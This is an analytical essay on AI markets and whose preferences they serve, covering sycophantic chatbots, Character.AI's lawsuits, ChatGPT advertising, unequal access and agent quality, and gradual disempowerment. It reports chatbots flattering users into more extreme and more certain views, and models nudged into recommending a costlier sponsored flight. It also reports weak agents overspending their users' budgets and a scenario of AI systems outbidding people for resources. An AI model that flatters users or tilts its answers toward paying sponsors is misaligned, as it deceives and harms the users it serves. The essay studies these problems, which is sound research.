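*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them, and short conversations with the sycophantic ones made their views more extreme and more certain. They also judged the sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased and the challenging ones to be highly biased. Their views became more extreme mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts, while they enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots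 validated them. If this finding holds up, a provider could remove much of what misleads people by making the choice of facts more balanced, and still keep much of what they enjoy.

The evidence is mixed, since an experiment mentioned earlier found less polarised behaviour after sycophantic chats. Most of these experiments also measure the effect of a brief conversation, whereas GPT-4o's defenders had used it for months. Research on longer use by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found worse outcomes among people who used ChatGPT for more of the day and those who saw it as a friend. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

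### Character.AI and the courts

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, decided to restrict chats for minors after facing claims over the deaths of children. Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters. Other families also sued. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. That October the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and in January 2026 it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

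Customers had little power to force that change. A child who depends on a character is among the last to leave, and the parents who bear the loss may never have used the product. A rival that turned such children away would have lost users. The ban came a year after Garcia sued, and the company cited press reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. Bad publicity can also hurt sales, so the market may have added to the pressure, but the lawsuits caused much of that publicity.

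Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December the company said that a bidder had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion. The platform will keep running under its new owner, without the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy is weak evidence that markets punish unsafe products, because companies go bankrupt for many reasons and Character.AI's customers could have left for a service that was no safer. Bankruptcy also makes lawsuits a weaker remedy, since a company that has run out of money can't fully compensate the next family that sues.

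### Exploited users or an unpopular taste

Critics can say that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's momentary reactions, found that users came back more often, and released it despite its own experts' doubts. On this view, users mistook agreement for understanding. Their later protests show how attached they had become, which is what one would expect from a product that exploits loneliness.

The users' defenders can answer that this argument can't be disproved, because critics can say the product was bad if people leave and that it hooked them if they stay. Many of those who wanted GPT-4o back were paying adults who could describe what they got from it, often comfort or help with creative work. A campaigner quoted by 量子位 insists that the campaign is neither delusion nor illness. Nobody calls readers exploited for preferring consoling novels, and Hutt would have told the critics to tolerate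 the users' preference for GPT-4o.

Researchers could settle some of this by telling users which of two answers came from a model trained to agree with them, then letting them choose. Users who knowingly pick that answer for comfort have a taste that others may not share. Any who switch to the other answer once they are told had misunderstood what they were choosing, and the finding that users see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased suggests that quite a few would switch.

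Providers may already have another kind of evidence, because ChatGPT users can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down in their settings. If people who set warmth low still give warm answers a thumbs-up, their considered choice conflicts with their momentary one. If their settings and ratings agree, the case that users are being exploited is weaker.

To test whether a model was good for its users, a company retiring it could withdraw it from a randomly chosen group a few months before the rest, then compare the two groups' sleep, mood and friendships. Asking people whether they still want the model back would be less informative, because people also get used to losing things that were good for them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from nearly everyone in ChatGPT at once, so it could not make this comparison.

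For now, the critics are much more convincing about the April update, where the evidence of approval came from a short trial and a thumbs-up button, than about an adult who knows the model's reputation, has tried its successors and still pays for it months later. Even that adult's choice is evidence only of their own preferences. If a chatbot persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel and needn't apologise, the other person in the quarrel is also harmed but doesn't get to rate the answer.

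## When advertisers pay: ChatGPT ads and auctions over generated text

People on ChatGPT's free plan choose the product but cast no dollar votes for it. Since February 2026, advertisers have paid OpenAI to reach them. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, dfewer calls the advertiser a second customer, "the one with the real money", and expects developers to start serving that customer instead of the user. So far OpenAI has sold advertisers a box below the answer. Researchers have worked out how a company could sell influence over the wording itself, which would give advertisers much more power over what people read.

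### From a US test to forty countries

Sam Altman once described advertising as a possible "last resort". In January 2026, as Fortune reported, OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. The test began in the United States on 9 February. Six weeks later, according to The State of Brand, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year from more than 600 advertisers. In May, OpenAI opened an online tool that lets small businesses buy ads themselves.

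On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ads had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, with tens of thousands of advertisers and ads running in more than 40 countries. The annualised figure is current monthly ad revenue extended over a year, as Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access* explains. OpenAI was earning about $83 million a month from ads and had not collected $1 billion.

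The ads go to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, but not to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company has promised always to offer some plan without ads, but it has not ruled out ads on other paid plans (*ChatGPT Shows Ads*).

Suppose a free ChatGPT user asks which mattress to buy. A custom language model infers what the user wants from the conversation, and OpenAI then runs an auction among advertisers, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The winner's ad appears below the answer in a card marked as sponsored. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also draw on past chats. Advertisers can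 also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match with its users, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI replied that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target a list and can't see who matched.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also promises to label every ad, keep ads visually separate from answers, and give advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never users' chats. These promises are voluntary, and OpenAI has already changed some of the related rules. In February it said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health. By August it accepted some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The limits are clearly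 loosening, although accepting a health advertiser is different from placing an ad beside a conversation about illness. OpenAI has not changed its promise about answers, but it also plans "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

When OpenAI announced its plans for ads, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked whether voluntary safeguards would hold once ads became central to the business. Ads aren't central yet, and most of OpenAI's revenue still comes from customers who pay for AI. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was heading for more than $40 billion in annualised revenue, which makes ads about a fortieth of the total.

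### What a free user is worth

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue comes to slightly less than $1 per user. A Plus subscriber paying $20 a month brings OpenAI $240 a year, about as much as it earns by showing ads to 240 average users.

This calculation understates what OpenAI earns from each person who sees ads. The billion weekly users include subscribers, minors and people in countries where ads had only just started or had not started. In March, fewer than 20 percent of eligible users saw an ad on a given day. Exposure has probably grown since then, and it depends on what people ask. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses. A later count, reported in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026), found them on 25 to 30 percent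 of commercial questions. But these corrections are too small to close the gap. If only one weekly user in ten ever saw an ad, OpenAI would earn about $10 from each. For that figure to reach $240, all the ad revenue would have to come from about four million people.

Revenue also isn't profit, and a subscriber who uses ChatGPT all day costs more to serve. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that also puts ad revenue at about $1 per free user per year, and estimates that the computing needed to answer that user's questions costs about $5. So OpenAI currently saves about $4 a year when a free user leaves, and it must want free users for other reasons, such as the chance that they will subscribe later or that ads will earn more. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40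 per free user.

In principle, advertising could make a market less wealth-weighted. Take the hundred users from the earlier example, where ten rich users would pay about $200 in total for default A and ninety poor users about $135 for default B. Suppose users leave if they get the wrong default, and advertisers pay $1 for each user who stays. A now brings in $210 and B brings in $225, so the provider chooses B. The ninety poor users get the default they prefer because advertisers pay for their attention, even though they have little money themselves.

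That result depends on advertisers paying the same for every user. If they instead pay according to what each user can afford to buy, say $20 for a rich user and $1 for a poor one, A brings in $400 and B still brings in $225. Companies that sell mattresses and holidays have a reason to prefer users with more money.

### Who sees the ads

An audit found that richer people saw fewer ads, although one might expect from the above that they would see more. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa published the study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, with Ro Encarnación in August 2026, and later discussed it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the audit's method and results.

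The team created 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial groups, based on neighbourhood demographics. Using 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and information-sector companies placed about 57 percent of the ads.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one fell by about 2 percent (an odds ratio of 0.98). If the same ratio holds at every income, an account whose income is $50,000 higher has only about 36 percent of the odds. Because 0.98 is rounded, that figure could be anywhere from about 28 percent (for a ratio of 0.975) to 47 percent (for 0.985). The team found no statistically significant link with race but warned that its sample was too small to settle the matter.

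The study can't show why this pattern occurred. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The results also don't include ad prices, so advertisers may still pay more per ad to reach rich users. The difference in exposure is probably larger among real users than among the simulated accounts, because richer people can more easily afford a plan without ads.

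### Selling the words themselves

An ad on a labelled card doesn't change the answer, but advertisers could also pay to influence the text itself. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, proposes an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over each word of a generated passage. This is a research design, and nobody has reported that ChatGPT ads work this way.

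A language model writes by giving every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, a probability and then drawing one at random. In the auction, each advertiser has its own model, which would write the text that advertiser wants. The auction averages the models' probabilities in proportion to the bids. With bids b₁ to bₙ, and with pᵢ(t) for the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t, the combined probability is

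q(t) = (b₁p₁(t) + … + bₙpₙ(t)) / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Suppose an airline bids 3 and a beach resort bids 1, and the next word could be "fly". The airline's model gives that word a probability of 0.8 and the resort's model gives it 0.2. The auction averages the two, weighted by bid, to get (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. With equal bids, the probability would be 0.5. The auction draws a word from the combined probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is equivalent to choosing one model at random to write each word, with probability proportional to its advertiser's bid, so the airline's model is chosen three-quarters of the time and the resort's one-quarter.

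Dütting and colleagues derive this average by minimising the total distance between the combined probabilities and those each advertiser prefers, with each advertiser's distance multiplied by its bid. The bids play the same part as Negishi's welfare weights in a competitive market, except that bidders state them directly, so nobody has to infer them from people's wealth.

The payment rule adapts the second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the lowest bid that would still have won. Imagine that the auction draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is below 0.65. Had the airline bid nothing, the cut-off would have been 0.2. The airline's payment depends on where the number falls:

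- Below 0.2, the word would have been "fly" anyway, so the airline pays nothing.
- Between 0.2 and 0.65, the bid changed the word. The airline pays the smallest bid that would have been enough. If the number is 0.5, that is 1, although the airline bid 3.
- Above 0.65, a different word appears and the airline pays nothing.

On average the airline pays about 0.38 per word. It pays only when its bid changed the text, and it pays more only if the result is closer to what it wanted. Dütting and colleagues show that such guarantees require a combining rule under which a higher bid never moves the text away from the bidder's preferences. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which resembles training on human feedback, can violate this requirement. Under that method, two advertisers who bid the same amount and both want a word half the time can get it five times in nine.

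Dütting and colleagues tried the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, with the invented companies Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. As the bids shifted, the text changed from an ad for the airline, to joint ads, to an ad for the resort. Some ads included offers that were not in the instructions, such as a week at the resort for $1,000 and 20 percent off all flights. When two rival hotels bid almost equal amounts, the model sometimes mixed up their names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", names that belonged to neither hotel. The researchers expect further training to fix this.

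The reader has no bid and no model in this auction, so the reader's interests carry no weight. If both advertisers' models give a false claim a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, whatever they bid. A guesthouse that can't afford to bid and residents who would prefer fewer tourists also have no influence. This is normal for advertising, and Dütting and colleagues intend their auction for space set aside for commercial content. Their design would be much more troubling if a company used it to write a chatbot's answers.

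Word-by-word averaging doesn't have to favour the rich. A provider could add a model that represents the reader and give it a large weight. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses fairness standards from social choice theory to combine people's preferences token by token, without bids or payments.

A company could tilt its answers without an auction by simply telling the model to do so. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models to favour a sponsor, and most recommended the sponsored flight even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. They also found that a short request from the user for a table worked as a remedy on twelve models, but users will only think of asking if they suspect the answer is biased.

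### Access, trust and leaving

OpenAI defends the ads by saying they help pay for free and cheap plans. Altman has said that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it. A user who can't afford $20 a month may well prefer an assistant with ads to a worse one or none.

Theory supports part of this. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a single platform that chooses its quality, prices and number of ads in *Monetizing Intelligence*. Ads can fund useful service for people who would get none if the platform sold only subscriptions. Some people on the plan with the most ads gain, but people on plans with fewer ads or none lose. Ads make the middle plans worse, so premium subscribers have a poorer alternative and the platform can charge them more for the same service. A moderate cap on ads can be best for users as a whole because it keeps some of the revenue while limiting the harm. The price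 rise would presumably be smaller in a market with several good providers, because subscribers could switch.

But if Kaiser and Schulze are right, ads currently cover only about a fifth of the computing cost of free use. Subscribers and investors must be covering most of the rest. The defence is therefore mainly about future ads, which would have to earn far more than today's. Kaiser and Schulze found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought American shops $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. One way to make the ads more valuable is to move them into the answers, but Rijo notes that this could make users lose trust in ChatGPT.

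Evidence so far on how users have reacted is mixed. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it didn't publish the figures. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most members of its consumer panel would accept ads in return for free access but were wary of ads that blur the line between information and promotion.

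Kaiser and Schulze instead studied behaviour, tracking visits to 1,898 online shops over 60 weeks. OpenAI introduced ads country by country and reached the European Union only on 24 August, so the researchers could use EU countries as a comparison group. After ads arrived in a country, the number of visitors reaching the shops through ChatGPT's unpaid links fell modestly, by an estimated 6 to 8 percent. Those who still came bought as often as before. Some people may have used ChatGPT less or trusted its links less, and others may have clicked on an ad instead.

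People who dislike ChatGPT's ads can switch to another chatbot. Google has said it has no plans for ads in Gemini, according to Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found*, and Anthropic mocked ChatGPT's ads in Super Bowl commercials. This competition gives OpenAI a good reason to keep its ads tolerable, as defenders of competition say it should.

Users can leave over ads they notice, but an answer tilted towards a product looks like any other. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted its model to favour a product. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites research in which a substantial share of readers missed a sponsored recommendation even when it was disclosed. An experiment that Ji and colleagues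 cite found that labelling an ad for a product users had asked about made them trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. That reaction is sensible, but it gives a provider that needs more ad revenue a reason to make its labels less conspicuous.

Switching providers would also achieve less if most of them came to depend on ads, because competition doesn't cancel a bias that all providers share. Rival mattress makers each want the user to buy their own mattress, but none of them earns anything if the user keeps the old one. Google now gets most of its revenue from ads, but its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in an early paper that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" (quoted in Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*).

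Outside researchers could test OpenAI's promise better than any single user can. They could enter the same shopping questions in free and paid accounts that use the same model, before and after particular companies start advertising. If an advertiser's products then became more prominent in the free answers but not in the paid ones, that would be strong evidence that advertising had influenced the answers. If OpenAI favored advertisers in both kinds of account, the bias would be harder to detect, although a product's rise soon after its maker began advertising would still be suspicious.

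## Rich and poor users: access, languages and the quality of agents

Free plans and ads let people use a chatbot without paying, so a market that weights preferences by spending doesn't necessarily exclude poor people. It may still give them a worse product, or a good product designed for other people's preferences.

### Use and national income

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index on how people use its AI model, Claude. It compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

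Across countries, Anthropic found that 1 percent more GDP per head was associated with 0.7 percent more use of Claude per person, an elasticity of 0.7. This means a country ten times as rich as another uses Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The estimate was still 0.7 in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) wrote that income explained uneven adoption well. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed the company's data and found that income doesn't explain adoption well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Both findings can be right, because a line through all countries may fit well due to the large gap between the richest and poorest, even if income explains little of the difference between two middle-income countries.

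Use is therefore less unequal than income. In the logarithmic case from the worked example, someone ten times as rich has ten times the welfare weight, but here they would use Claude only five times as much. However, companies respond to spending, and some use is free. If spending per conversation also rises with income, its elasticity adds to that of use, so an elasticity of only 0.3 would make total spending on Claude rise in proportion to income. That seems likely, since free plans appeal most to people with little money, but checking it would require revenue figures by country.

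The gap has not been closing. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of the total in Anthropic's March report (Anthropic (2026)), up from 45 percent. PPC Land, a trade publication, dates that rise to the three months from November 2025 to February 2026. Within the United States, by contrast, the share of the ten states with the highest use fell from 40 to 38 percent. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that by July Australia had the world's highest use per person, at more than six times what its population would predict.

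Claude is one product, and its early users favoured specialised work such as coding. Microsoft instead estimates the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from anonymous data on Microsoft's software and adjusts for access to devices and mobile use. The adjustment probably matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone. Misra and colleagues also found that the estimated share correlates strongly with GDP.

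Microsoft (2026) put AI use in the first half of 2025 at 22.9 percent in the Global North and 13.1 percent in the Global South, its term for most of the world's poorer countries. The figures rose to 24.7 and 14.1 percent in the second half of the year, and Microsoft (2026) reported 27.5 and 15.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The gap thus grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points.

Measured in percentage points, AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during 2025, as Microsoft reported, but each region grew by about 8 percent of its starting level. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South in early 2025, and 1.79 times as likely a year later. The relative gap therefore widened only slightly, though the South showed no sign of catching up. Income does not fully explain adoption, since the United States, at 31.3 percent,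 ranked only 21st, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 percent.

Making AI cheaper, or even free, can't close the whole gap. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use it.

### Languages with little text or little money

Models learn a language mainly from text, and there is far more English than Lao online. Researchers call a language *low-resource* if little digital text exists in it. Someone who speaks only a low-resource language may get worse answers than an English speaker on the same plan.

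They may also pay more. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens. Developers usually choose these so that common strings in the training text take few tokens, which means that words from languages that are rarer in that text break into more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a message takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in Lao. A software developer who pays by the token pays three times as much for the Lao version. The reply also takes longer, and because a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, it can take in only a third as much Lao text. A user on a flat monthly plan doesn't pay this surcharge but may reach the plan's limits sooner.

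A language may be badly served because there is too little text to train on, or because its speakers have too little money to make the work worthwhile. Microsoft researchers partly separated these causes by adjusting for GDP and internet access. They found that countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, still use AI less, so low income isn't the only obstacle.

The adjustment accounts for what each user can afford, but a provider deciding whether to improve its model's Lao also considers what all Lao speakers together would pay. This total matters because the provider has to cover a fixed cost, and it depends on the number of speakers as well as their incomes. A rich country with few speakers can therefore have the same problem as a poor one with many. The amount of text in a language also depends partly on money, since people write more online when they can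 afford computers and when publishers can make a living. A better test would compare languages with similar amounts of text but very different total speaker incomes. If models work equally well in these languages, lack of text is the main problem. If they work better in the languages with higher total incomes, money matters too.

Recent growth in Asia suggests that language can limit AI use even among people who can afford it. Microsoft attributes part of the region's faster adoption in early 2026 to better AI performance in Asian languages, with the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Koreans and Japanese could afford a subscription before the models improved. It is harder to tell why the models improved, because providers have both plenty of Korean and Japanese text and plenty of paying customers who speak those languages.

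### When one side has the better agent

An AI agent acts for its user, for example by booking travel, filling in forms or haggling over a price. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for differences in power and opportunity that arise because some people have better agents, or more of them, or because others have none. These advantages compound, so a company that runs thousands of excellent agents can do things that someone with a single mediocre agent can't attempt. Even people with identical agents may get different results, because some know better how to use them.

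When agents compete with one another, an improvement in one person's agent can leave someone else worse off. If the dealer selling you a car gets a better negotiating agent, you may pay more even though your own agent hasn't changed. Most software doesn't create this problem. Your spreadsheet program works as well as before if a neighbour buys a better one.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models by having them haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. It was told to get the lowest price it could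 within that budget, and the seller was told to maximise profit. They took turns for up to 30 rounds, while GPT-4o recorded each offer and judged whether the buyer had accepted.

To estimate the monetary effect of unequal ability, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing.

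| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
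| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

A weak agent cost buyers 1 to 2 percent and sellers 9.5 percent on average. The sellers' loss is a share of revenue, so their profit falls by a larger percentage. A trader who buys an item for $80 and sells it for $100 makes $20, but if the price falls by 9.5 percent, the profit falls to $10.50. People who live by selling, such as market traders and freelancers, may therefore have the most to lose from a weak agent. However, the average payment in these deals was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the last column, and the percentages may not apply to small trades.

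Weak agents also overspent more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent or less for the strongest models, and this happened most when the budget was small, so it fell on the users who could least afford it. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. Average discounts were nearly 9 points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, though some of that gap is automatic, since an agent with a small budget has to hold out for a low price.

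GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and crude errors seem to disappear fairly early as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested bargaining in supply chains. One side accepted a loss in 22.4 percent of agreed deals with the weakest group of models, 0.6 percent with mid-range models and none with the leading ones. If cheap models are now as good as mid-range ones were, poor users may no longer need to worry about agents that accept a loss by mistake, though they could still lose to a better bargainer.

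In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled for them without further instructions. In two of the market's four runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best.

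For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, about 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Buyers with the weaker agent lost far more than in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because a broken bike has no retail price to start from. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment with second-hand books, the model again mattered more to the bargaining than the instructions did. A user therefore can't easily make up for a cheap agent with better instructions.

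The employees did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that would often occur by chance. This counts against the expectation that customers will punish a provider for a weak agent. It may also mean that a few dollars matter little to staff at an AI company, who cared more about which things they took home. They would matter more to someone with a high marginal utility of money.

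AI agents could also help people who now bargain badly. Most people rarely negotiate, while companies do it routinely, so an ordinary buyer may do better with a decent agent than alone. Sharp and colleagues point out that widely available agents could compare shops, spot deceptive practices and claim benefits that people miss because the forms are too difficult. The experiments above can't test this, because they compare good agents with worse ones and include no one without an agent.

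### How long a poorer user has to wait

Falling prices are the strongest evidence against a lasting divide in quality. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. An earlier paper, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), estimated a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

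If prices fall 13-fold a year, someone with a hundredth of another person's budget can afford the same capability about 22 months later. If they fall fivefold a year, the wait is nearly three years. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later, possibly because companies can charge extra for a new capability only until rivals match it. If so, competition causes some of the price drop, and poor users benefit even though companies weren't competing for their business.

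People can also download models whose weights are public and run them without paying a provider. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Many people cannot afford such a card, but a local company or university can run a model for many users.

There are reasons to discount these figures. Test scores are an imperfect measure of useful work, and prices may not fall as much for advice in Lao as they have for mathematics and chess. Investors also subsidize some of today's low prices. Ads, for instance, cover only a small part of what free use of ChatGPT costs. The best models also keep improving, and Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress at the frontier has come from models that cost more to run.

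Whether a wait of two or three years matters depends on the task. A good tutor helps a student learn algebra just as much if a richer student has a better one. But a buyer bargaining over a flat gains little from an agent as good as last year's best if the seller has this year's best. Falling prices therefore help poor users a great deal with their own work, but much less when their agents face richer people's agents.

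### Access without a say

A person can use an excellent free model but have no influence over how it behaves. For example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying ChatGPT users.

Large numbers of users can partly make up for their lack of money. Anthropic reports that India accounted for 5.8 percent of use of Claude's chat service in November 2025, second only to the United States, even though the average Indian uses it little. A provider that hopes some of those people will subscribe one day has reason to care what they want, but it has to wait, because free users bring in little or nothing until they subscribe.

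There is little evidence so far that models share the opinions of the rich. In the OpinionQA test, the rich were not always the group whose opinions the models matched best. But that test compared rich and poor Americans, and the larger differences in wealth are between countries. An assistant could treat all Americans alike and still give a Nigerian user answers that assume American norms about family duties, religion or when to see a doctor.

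Open models offer another kind of influence, since anyone who has the weights can retrain a copy to behave differently. Sharp and colleagues caution that retraining takes computing power and expertise, so it helps a national university more than a villager. Retraining a copy also doesn't change the models other people use.

Researchers could estimate the welfare weights implied by a provider's choices, as Berry and colleagues did for radio. Each time a company adds a language or changes a default for one region, it judges that pleasing the users it expects to benefit is worth the cost. If companies regularly improved a language with five million well-off speakers before one with fifty million poor speakers, at a similar cost and with a similar amount of training text, this would show that they put a low weight on poor users, however cheap those users' access had become.

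## If AI replaces wages: whose demand would steer the economy

A market's welfare weights depend on who has money, and most people get their money by working. If AI systems did most of the work, people who live on wages would have less influence in every market, including the one for AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of the economy this way without any AI system seizing power. Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that democracies can tax the winners and pay everyone else, who would keep steering the economy as customers.

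### From wages to influence

The economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* has eight steps. Some are measured facts, some are forecasts, and some follow from earlier steps.

1. Firms produce what people will pay for, and households do most of the paying. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. *(Measured.)*
2. Households can pay mainly because they work. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour. *(Measured, though the figure depends on the data series.)*
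3. AI will do nearly all cognitive work better or more cheaply than people. A calculator still needs somebody to decide what to calculate, but AI can increasingly make that decision too, which leaves displaced workers with no harder job to move into. *(Forecast.)*
4. Competition makes firms adopt AI. A company that insists on human workers or close human oversight loses to one that doesn't. *(Forecast.)*
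5. Wages shrink as a share of income. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, ordinary households' share of spending shrinks too. *(Follows from steps 2 to 4.)*
6. Production shifts towards whoever now has the money, which could be the people who own AI systems or the AI systems themselves. *(Follows if firms still respond to demand. That AI systems will control money is a forecast.)*
7. People also lose their hold on production. Strikes stop working, and a harmful industry that nobody wants to join can use AI workers. *(Follows from step 3.)*
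8. Governments can't be relied on to reverse this, because they will also depend less on their citizens. *(Forecast, and the most disputed step.)*

The milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe is "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. The worse one is "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

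The labour share has been less stable than the argument suggests. Kulveit and colleagues use a series in which it stays near 60 percent for over a century. But in the official series for American nonfarm businesses, the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). AI can't explain most of this decline, because the share had already fallen a long way before today's AI systems existed. Even the recent productivity gains predate AI, according to an economist cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg 2026). So a further fall would not by itself show that AI was replacing workers.

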